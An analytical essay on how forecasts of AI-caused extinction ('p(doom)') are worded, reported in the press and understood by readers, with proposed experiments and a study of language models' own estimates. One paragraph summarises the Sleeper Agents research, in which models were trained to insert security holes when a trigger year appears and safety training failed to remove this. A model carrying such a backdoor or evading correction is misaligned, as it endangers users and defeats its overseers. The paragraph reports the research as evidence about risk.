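The most relevant review, *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024), offers little help in choosing among these formats. It covers 413 studies that tested how people respond to different ways of communicating uncertainty. It calls uncertainty *shallow* if a communicator can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, *medium* if she can only rank them by likelihood, and *deep* if she can't even rank them. The uncertainty in a dice roll is shallow, and the review's example of deep uncertainty is the outbreak of future pandemics.

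Of the 413 studies, 288 dealt only with shallow uncertainty, 44 with medium and 59 with both. At most 22 studies, about 5 percent, tested deep uncertainty, including nine whose level the reviewers couldn't determine. They attribute the gap partly to shallow uncertainty being easier to test and partly to theory. Experimenters usually compare people's answers with a standard from probability theory, which requires numbers.

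The review's definition of shallow uncertainty includes subjective probabilities, so an experiment on "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" would count as shallow. The gap it reports is in research on how to communicate when experts can't agree on any number, not in research on percentages. Researchers have also rarely studied whether another approach would work better in such cases. Lammers and colleagues suggest describing scenarios.

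The review can't show that nobody has tested extinction forecasts. It covers work published up to 2020, before p(doom) became widely known, and the reviewers screened only 1,200 of more than 157,000 search results, using a machine-learning program to help choose which ones to screen.

A later study varied the format of a question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails and a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

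The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. It also measured how people express their own beliefs, not how they understand someone else's forecast. But it suggests that many people have no settled number in mind for the chance of extinction, and that comparisons with coins and lightning could strongly affect how they judge a p(doom).

### An experiment on denominators

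Researchers could compare the formats directly. Everyone would read the same sentence: "An AI researcher says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill every human being by the end of 2036." Each person would then be randomly assigned to one of seven groups:

| Group | What people see next |
|---|---|
| Plain | nothing more |
| Worlds | "Imagine 100 futures that she thinks are equally likely. AI kills everyone in 10 of them." |
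| Record | "Of every 100 other events she has given a 10 percent chance, about 10 have happened." |
| Model | "She put her own estimates into a computer model. AI killed everyone in 10 of every 100 runs." |
| Die | "That is the chance of rolling a 1 with a ten-sided die." |
| People grid | 100 human figures, 10 of them red |
| Worlds grid | 100 circles, 10 of them empty, with the caption above |

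There is no group for experts, because "ten of 100 experts expect it" would be a different forecast.

As in the experiment proposed earlier on the word "doom", participants would first explain the forecast in their own words. They would then answer a question adapted from one that Juanchich and Sirota asked about rain:

*Based on this forecast, which statement is absolutely true?*

- *AI will certainly kill people by the end of 2036, but it is uncertain how many.*
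- *AI will certainly kill people by the end of 2036, but it is uncertain when.*
- *It is not certain that AI will kill anyone by the end of 2036.*
- *Other (please explain).*

A second question would be whether the 10 percent came from past cases, a physical measurement, a vote among experts or the researcher's own judgement. Her own judgement is the correct answer in every group, including the model group, where the computer only processed her estimates.

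The questions would need a pilot study. Juanchich and Sirota wrote three, but answers to one were almost unrelated to answers to the other two, so they left it out of their analysis.

If 75 percent of the plain group answered the first question correctly, the researchers would need about 250 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 85 percent. Comparing six formats with the plain sentence gives six chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 380 per group, or 2,660 people across the seven groups.

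The grid of people should produce more wrong answers to the first question than the grid of worlds. If it doesn't, the redesign is unnecessary. People shown the die or the model may do well on the first question but badly on the second, if the format leads them to think that somebody measured or calculated the risk.

The researchers could also show a second sample the same formats for a 10 percent chance that a river will flood a town next year, and explain that the river flooded the town in 10 of the past 100 years. For the river, "past cases" would be the correct answer to the second question. If people gave that answer about as often for AI as for the river, they would not be distinguishing between a number based on a count and one based only on judgment.

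## How a personal belief comes to be heard as a measurement

People can state a probability in personal or impersonal terms. Someone who says "I am 80 percent certain that it will rain" is describing their own state of mind, while "There is an 80 percent chance of rain" sounds like a fact about the weather. Hubinger used personal wording when he wrote "I personally think it is >10%", but many of the people who repeated his estimate made it impersonal, so some of their readers may have mistaken his belief for a measurement.

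### "I think" and "there is"

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested, without offering data, that "my probability is" suits uncertainty in a person's mind and "the probability is" suits uncertainty in the world. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, tested how listeners respond to such wordings. They asked 192 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate eight sentences about whether it would rain the next day, on a scale from 1 (the speaker's subjective opinion) to 4 ("objective facts, computation, and/or consensus").

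| Personal wording | Rating | Impersonal wording | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | It is 80% certain | 3.04 |
| I am 80% sure | 2.08 | It is 80% sure | 2.89 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | There is an 80% probability | 3.12 |
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 | There is an 80% chance | 3.01 |

Impersonal wording raised the rating by about one point, a third of the scale. Hubinger's sentence is closest to "I think there is an 80% probability", which people rated nearer to opinion than to fact.

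Participants saw all eight sentences, so they could compare the wordings, which the reader of a single headline can't do. The psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen also objected that "I think there is an 80% probability" expresses doubt twice, in "I think" and in "probability". That objection doesn't apply to "I am 80% certain" and "It is 80% certain", whose ratings still differed by 0.8 points. A more serious problem is that the top of the scale combines facts, calculation and consensus, so a rating of 3 could mean that people thought somebody had measured the chance of rain, or only that they thought most forecasters agreed.

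The choice between "sure" and "chance" may affect listeners too. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that "sure" suggests epistemic uncertainty, about something a person could know, while "chance" suggests aleatory uncertainty, about something random. In one of their studies, 128 students read pairs of statements. In one pair, one speaker was "90% sure" that Chip had worn a vest the week before, and the other thought there was "a 90% chance" that he had. Of the 105 students in the main analysis, 92 percent decided that the "sure" speaker had seen Chip that week and the "chance" speaker was thinking about how often he wore vests. Across ten such pairs, 61 to 92 percent answered as the researchers expected.

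The students had to match reasons to speakers, which probably made the difference look larger than it would in ordinary conversation. When Fox and Ülkümen had people rate whether the speaker of each rain sentence was reasoning from similar days, sentences with "chance" and "probability" scored only 0.13 points higher than those with "sure" and "certain".

Hubinger used neither "sure" nor "chance", and the reporters who needed a noun mostly chose "chance", since English has few natural alternatives. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 154 other students which wording sounded more natural for events such as a big earthquake in Los Angeles. When the students considered an event no more than 50 percent likely, they preferred "I think there is a chance" to "I am sure" 68 percent of the time. Few people would say "I am 10 percent sure that AI will kill everyone". People therefore usually state a low p(doom)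 as a "chance", which listeners associate with frequencies, although the number is not based on frequencies.

### Which wording people trust

A number can sound objective without being more persuasive. Løhre and Teigen compared personal and impersonal wording in five studies in 2016. According to Fox and Ülkümen, Løhre and Teigen concluded that impersonal statements seem more reliable, while personal ones reveal more about the speaker's views and make the speaker more accountable. In one study, participants said how high a probability should be before someone advises a patient to take a new treatment. Their average answer was 60 percent for impersonal statements and about 69 percent for personal ones.

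This could mean that people trust personal statements less and want a higher number to compensate. The title of Løhre and Teigen's paper, "There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain", suggests another explanation. If people routinely give higher numbers with "I am certain" for the same event, 69 percent in personal wording may express no more confidence than 60 percent in impersonal wording.

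Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, avoided this problem by using words instead of numbers. They showed 256 French speakers three football predictions from Leo, an ordinary member of the public. Half the predictions began "I am" and half "It is", followed by "very uncertain", "not certain" or "almost certain" that a team would win. Participants thought the "It is" predictions were more informative and relied more on statistics. They also thought Leo knew more when he said "It is" with "not certain" or "almost certain", but not with "very uncertain", the closest of the three to a 10 percent chance.

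The result changed when the speaker was an expert. In a further experiment, 81 psychology students in Birmingham read predictions from Miro, who had either watched every match for five years or barely followed the sport. The students thought the expert knew more when he said "I am almost certain" than when he said "It is almost certain". They thought the opposite for the novice. In an unpublished 1997 study by Fox and Malle, most people likewise preferred to follow a professor who used personal wording and an undergraduate who used impersonal wording.

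Løhre and Teigen later studied how people perceive leaders who admit uncertainty (*When leaders disclose uncertainty*, 2023). In a talk, Juanchich (2024) summarised the research as showing that people trust "it is very uncertain" more than "I am very uncertain", except when an expert is talking. That exception rests on small studies. The Birmingham experiment had only about 20 people in each combination of speaker and wording, and the effect on students' willingness to bet on the expert's advice fell just short of significance.

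If the exception holds, Hubinger lost no credibility by writing "I personally think". Readers who regarded him as an expert may even have given his estimate more weight because of it. People can also recognise a statement as an opinion and still rely on it too much, so labelling a p(doom) as a belief wouldn't necessarily stop them from overrating it. In Birmingham, the choice of "I" or "It" had no detectable effect on whether students thought a prediction came from past results or from intuition. The evidence that wording changes how objective a statement sounds is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes where people think the number came from.

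### How the wording changed in the press

Some reports presented the probability as a person's belief. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quoted a BBC report that Hubinger "believes there is a greater than 10% chance". Slashdot gives each story a joke department name, and this story's was "shared-personal-beliefs".

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the number first in the headline and the researcher after it, with "says" in place of "think". The article's opening sentence says Hubinger "warned there is a more than 10% chance", and the next calls this a "revelation", a word that suits a known fact better than an opinion. The subheading's joke was that the probability was slightly lower than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The two percentages have very different origins,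 since forecasters can base playoff odds on many seasons of results.

Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) also dropped "more than", which turned a minimum into an exact estimate. The article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence. In *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), Newsradio 600 KOGO replaced the ten years with "soon" in the headline and wrote in the summary that Hubinger "warns of a >10% chance". To warn *of* something usually implies that it exists, as when a sign warns of a steep drop.

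The date changed as well. The subheading of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) read "within the decade", which many readers would take to mean by 2030, although the article read "within the next decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gave the wrong date and the wrong person, but the summary below it correctly attributed the estimate to Hubinger. Coxon had written of "the end of the decade" without giving a percentage, so the headline seems to have merged his post with Hubinger's.

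The data journalist Amanda Shendruk made the same slip in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), an article criticising the estimate. She quoted Hubinger's sentence in full, including "within the next decade", and a few lines later described the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

Moving the deadline makes the forecast much more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030:

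1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044.

Someone who put the chance at 10 percent by the end of 2030 would put it at about 22 percent over ten years if the yearly risk stayed the same. The gap is probably wider for Hubinger, who worried more about future systems than existing ones and so would presumably place more of the risk in the later years.

Reporters had been treating p(doom) as more than an opinion for some time. Shendruk notes that The New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic" in 2023. The word "statistic" fits the median answer in a survey of AI researchers, which describes the researchers surveyed, but it doesn't fit one person's p(doom).

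The language studies suggest why impersonal wording might spread even if no reporter intends to mislead. Juanchich and colleagues asked 131 Norwegian students to choose the more natural sentence. The students chose "I am" 88 percent of the time for matters that anyone could look up, such as whether Toulouse is in France, but chose "It is" 63 percent of the time for questions that nobody can settle, such as whether there is life on other planets. The fate of humanity is also a question that nobody can settle. People also tended to copy each other's wording. About 70 percent of participants chose an "it is" sentence to contradict a speaker who had said "It is certain that Laura will pass her exam", compared with 36 percent if the speaker had said "I am certain".

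Ülkümen and colleagues also analysed 965 expressions of uncertainty in The New York Times from 2008 and 2009. Words such as "chance" and "likely", as opposed to "sure" and "confident", made up 59 percent of the first-person expressions and 73 percent of the others. This research suggests that a reporter describing someone else's belief about an unknowable event will find it natural to write "there is a chance", though none of it tested how reporters rewrite a source's words.

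### The critics' argument

A few days after Hubinger's post, two writers argued that he should not have given a number at all. Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, called it "wildly irresponsible". Shendruk described the estimate as "a hunch with a percent sign". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an expert states a percentage, listeners assume that it rests on data.
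2. Hubinger's percentage does not rest on data.
3. So stating it misleads listeners.

Gold says that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk thinks the number "sounds scientific", as if Hubinger knew something the rest of us don't. This is plausible, since Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues found in 2004 that people trusted a hypothetical doctor's account of a risk more when it included numbers. The words "statistic" and "revelation" also suggest that some journalists took p(doom) for more than an opinion.

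But apparently nobody has tested the premise on p(doom), and the rain ratings suggest that whether it holds depends on the wording people read. Participants rated "I think there is an 80% probability" close to opinion and "There is an 80% chance" close to fact. Readers of Hubinger's own post may therefore have recognised a personal judgement that readers of Maxwell's headline missed. The speaker in the rain study was unidentified, though, and an impressive job title might make even a statement with "I think" sound like a finding.

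Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing each person either Hubinger's own words or an impersonal version, with or without his job title, and using the same four-point scale. If answers varied as much as they did for rain, about 165 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The scale should separate measurement from consensus, which Fox and Ülkümen's scale did not.

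If "data" means past cases or a tested model, Shendruk is right that Hubinger has none. But people also form reasonable beliefs from other evidence, including arguments and experiments on related questions. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger, researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The result is evidence that developers could fail to correct a dangerous AI system, which is one step in the argument that AI might kill everyone.

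Such evidence can raise or lower a probability without fixing its value. Under Bayes' theorem, a person's odds after seeing the evidence are

odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two people agree that everything they have read about AI is five times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. One started at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and ends at 5 to 99, or about 5 percent. The other started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and ends at 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet their estimates differ by a factor of seven. Gold says that estimates like Hubinger's come mostly from "priors and judgment", meaning what people believed beforehand and how they weigh what they learn. That fairly describes these two people. Gold also writes that the number "has no evidence behind it",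 but that doesn't follow, since both people would have given a lower number without the evidence.

Gold also questions Hubinger's expertise. Hubinger finished college in 2019 and has less than ten years of professional experience, and Gold thinks people in Hubinger's field often know little about how governments, infrastructure or other complex systems fail. That knowledge is relevant to whether an AI could kill everyone. But nobody has long experience of aligning large language models, because the models are recent, and Hinton, an older researcher, gives an estimate similar to Hubinger's.

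Shendruk goes further and writes that expert guesses about AI are no better than anyone else's. She cites a caveat in the paper on the large survey of AI researchers, that experts have often forecast poorly and that the survey itself showed signs of inaccuracy. This is a good reason not to treat the experts' numbers as reliable, but it doesn't show that someone who has never studied AI would do equally well.

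Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that Hubinger was responsible for how people would understand him. He said that the estimate was his own. If readers misunderstood only after a headline had removed "I personally think", most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the headline. The critics could answer that a senior researcher should expect reporters to shorten his words, especially on a subject like this. That argument would be strong if he had prepared a statement, but it is weaker here because he wrote the post the same evening in answer to a colleague.

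### What is lost without the number

Gold recommends that people who are worried about AI explain how things could go wrong and leave out the probability. But he and Hubinger both accept that AI "poses serious risks", and if they used only those words, a reader would not discover that they disagree.

Words for risk are vague even in medicine. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed calling any risk above 1 percent "high". When Dianne Berry and colleagues later asked people what "high risk" meant, students and even doctors gave figures of around 40 to 50 percent. A politician who heard that AI carries a "high risk" of extinction would not know whether the speaker meant anything above 1 percent or something closer to 50.

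Stating a number can also expose a disagreement quickly. In a debate about superintelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1 percent. Listeners could tell that the two disagreed about more than the cost of regulation. If Tegmark also thought the danger was that small, Ball's opposition to a policy Tegmark supported might make perfect sense to him.

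Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. He retells a story about planners at a computer manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether customers would want it in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and game consoles. Even an accurate forecast could have led them to the wrong decision. A p(doom) is limited in the same way because it leaves out how AI would kill everyone and what might prevent it. But this is a reason to add an explanation to the number, and the phrase "serious risk" needs one just as much.

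Speakers sometimes also admit that they have little basis for the number. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton suggested that a p(doom) of 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The most natural way to reconcile these remarks is that Hinton can rule out very high and very low values to his own satisfaction but has no method for choosing between, say, 5 percent and 20 percent.

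The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed in 1995 that the precision of a forecast should match the uncertainty of the event. By that standard, Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is better than "11.3 percent", and a range such as "somewhere between 3 and 30 percent" might be better still. Fox and Ülkümen suspect that precise numbers such as 87 percent make a statement sound especially impersonal and statistical, but they did not test this idea.

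### When "not measured" becomes "nothing to worry about"

Listeners can also make the opposite mistake. When they learn that nobody measured a p(doom), they may conclude that it is meaningless or that the risk is tiny. Shendruk heads one part of her article "A meaningless prediction".

Suppose Hubinger had instead written, "I personally think it is less than 0.01 percent within the next decade." That estimate would have been no better measured than his actual one, but it would hardly have made the news, and people who worry about AI would have wanted to know why he was so confident. If listeners learned nothing from the number, they should have reacted to both posts in the same way.

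Listeners mainly learn what Hubinger believes. How much they should change their own minds depends on how well informed and sincere they think he is. Harford points out that people also make forecasts to attract attention or build a reputation, and Shendruk considers it a safe bet that somebody benefits when AI insiders warn of extinction. A listener who suspects such motives has reason to discount the estimate. In Hubinger's case, the suspicion fits poorly with the rest of his post, where he admitted that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

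It is a separate mistake to conclude that an unmeasured risk is a small one, as Stuart Russell's example of the message from aliens showed. People who dismiss the risk of extinction are also relying on an estimate, even if they never state it. Imagine a safety rule that would cost $50 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of its value. If each of 8 billion lives is worth only $100,000, everyone together is worth $800 trillion, and the rule pays for itself when

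p × 0.1 × $800 trillion > $50 billion,

which is true for any p above about 0.06 percent. Someone who rejects the rule because extinction is too unlikely must believe that the probability is lower than that. They have no more data for "less than 0.06 percent" than Hubinger has for "more than 10 percent".

They might also reject the rule because they doubt that it would reduce the risk, or because they fear that it would increase the risk, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to restricting AI. Shendruk's main concern is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as scams that use faked videos of politicians. A person could accept all of these arguments about what governments should do and still believe that extinction is fairly likely.

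### Asking 241 language models

In November 2026, a number close to Hubinger's appeared in a form that looks much more like a measurement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 AI researcher survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

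| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 4.6 / √241, or about 0.6 percentage points, for the models' mean, and about 1.2 points for the researchers'. A careless reader could conclude that the risk is 10.2 percent, give or take 0.6, and that the models have measured it twice as precisely as the experts.

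The margin of error applies only to the average answer. Suppose t is the probability that the available evidence really supports. Each model's answer can then be written as

answer = t + b + e,

where b is an error that all the models share and e is an error peculiar to one model. Averaging many answers makes the e terms cancel out, but it leaves b untouched. With a million models, the average would settle very precisely on t + b, and nobody would know how large b was.

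The models are likely to share an error because developers train them on much of the same text. Kauk writes that their answers "likely echo training data", including published surveys of experts, and that "model outputs are not beliefs". In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Agreement among models trained on the same articles is similarly weak evidence that a p(doom) is correct.

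The match with Hubinger's figure is not confirmation either, because he gave a minimum probability that everyone dies in a single decade, while the models answered a question that has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment. The models probably did not get the number from him, since half of them came out before March 2026, six months before his post.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0 percent at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (units of text) to 13.2 percent at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk says capable models may be beginning to base their answers partly on knowledge of what they can do. But they might also have absorbed more of the writing about AI risk. To find out, Kauk suggests removing published estimates from the training data and seeing whether the answers change.

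The study shows that people who ask a chatbot for its p(doom) will probably get an answer near 10 percent, whichever company made it, with little sign that the researchers' own answers ranged from 0 to 100. Newer models agree even more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for those released before March. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If journalists report the chatbots' answers and developers train the next models on those reports, the 10 percent figure could seem better supported each time without anyone learning more about the danger.

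### Wordings that keep the belief with the believer

Someone reporting a p(doom) can avoid these misreadings by stating whose estimate it is, what event it concerns, by when, and what it is based on. The table compares five ways of reporting Hubinger's estimate, assuming he meant the probability that AI *will* kill everyone.

| Wording | Believer | Event | Time span | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
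| A. "AI poses a serious risk to humanity." | no | vague | no | no |
| B. "There's a 10 percent chance of AI doom." | no | vague | no | no |
| C. "There is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036." | no | yes | yes | no |
| D. "Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036." | yes | yes | yes | no |
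| E. The same as D, followed by: "This is his own judgement, based on arguments and on experiments with today's AI. Nobody can calculate the chance from past cases." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Naming the believer has the best experimental support, because the rain ratings differed greatly between "I think" and "there is". But those sentences were all in the speaker's own voice, and neither Fox and Ülkümen nor Juanchich and colleagues tested "Hubinger thinks", the form a reporter has to use. It presumably works the same way, but readers might treat a newspaper's report of a belief as more authoritative than the belief itself.

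The evidence for naming the event is indirect, since it comes from misreadings of rain and election forecasts. No experiment has compared "kill everyone" with "doom". The case for a calendar date is mainly logical, because "by September 2036" can't turn into "by 2030" as easily as "within the next decade" did. No one has tested whether a date also helps readers judge the risk.

Least is known about the effect of stating the basis for an estimate. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* examines whether speakers with stronger evidence seem more certain, and argues that the effect of evidence differs between subjective evaluations and objective statements. This is some reason to think listeners pay attention to evidence when they hear about it. But seeming certain is different from having measured something, and the study did not concern probabilities of extinction.

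A sentence about the number's basis could also backfire. If wording E said only that nobody can calculate the chance, some readers might decide that Hubinger had made the number up and that they could ignore it. The words about arguments and experiments should make that less likely, but they might lead other readers to think the experiments produced the 10 percent. Researchers who test the wording should look for both mistakes, for example by asking people where the number came from and whether the lack of past cases means the risk is high, low or neither.

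Wording E is too long for a headline, but D is not. "Anthropic researcher thinks AI is over 10% likely to kill everyone by 2036" includes the believer, the event and the date, and is shorter than the headline Tom's Hardware used.
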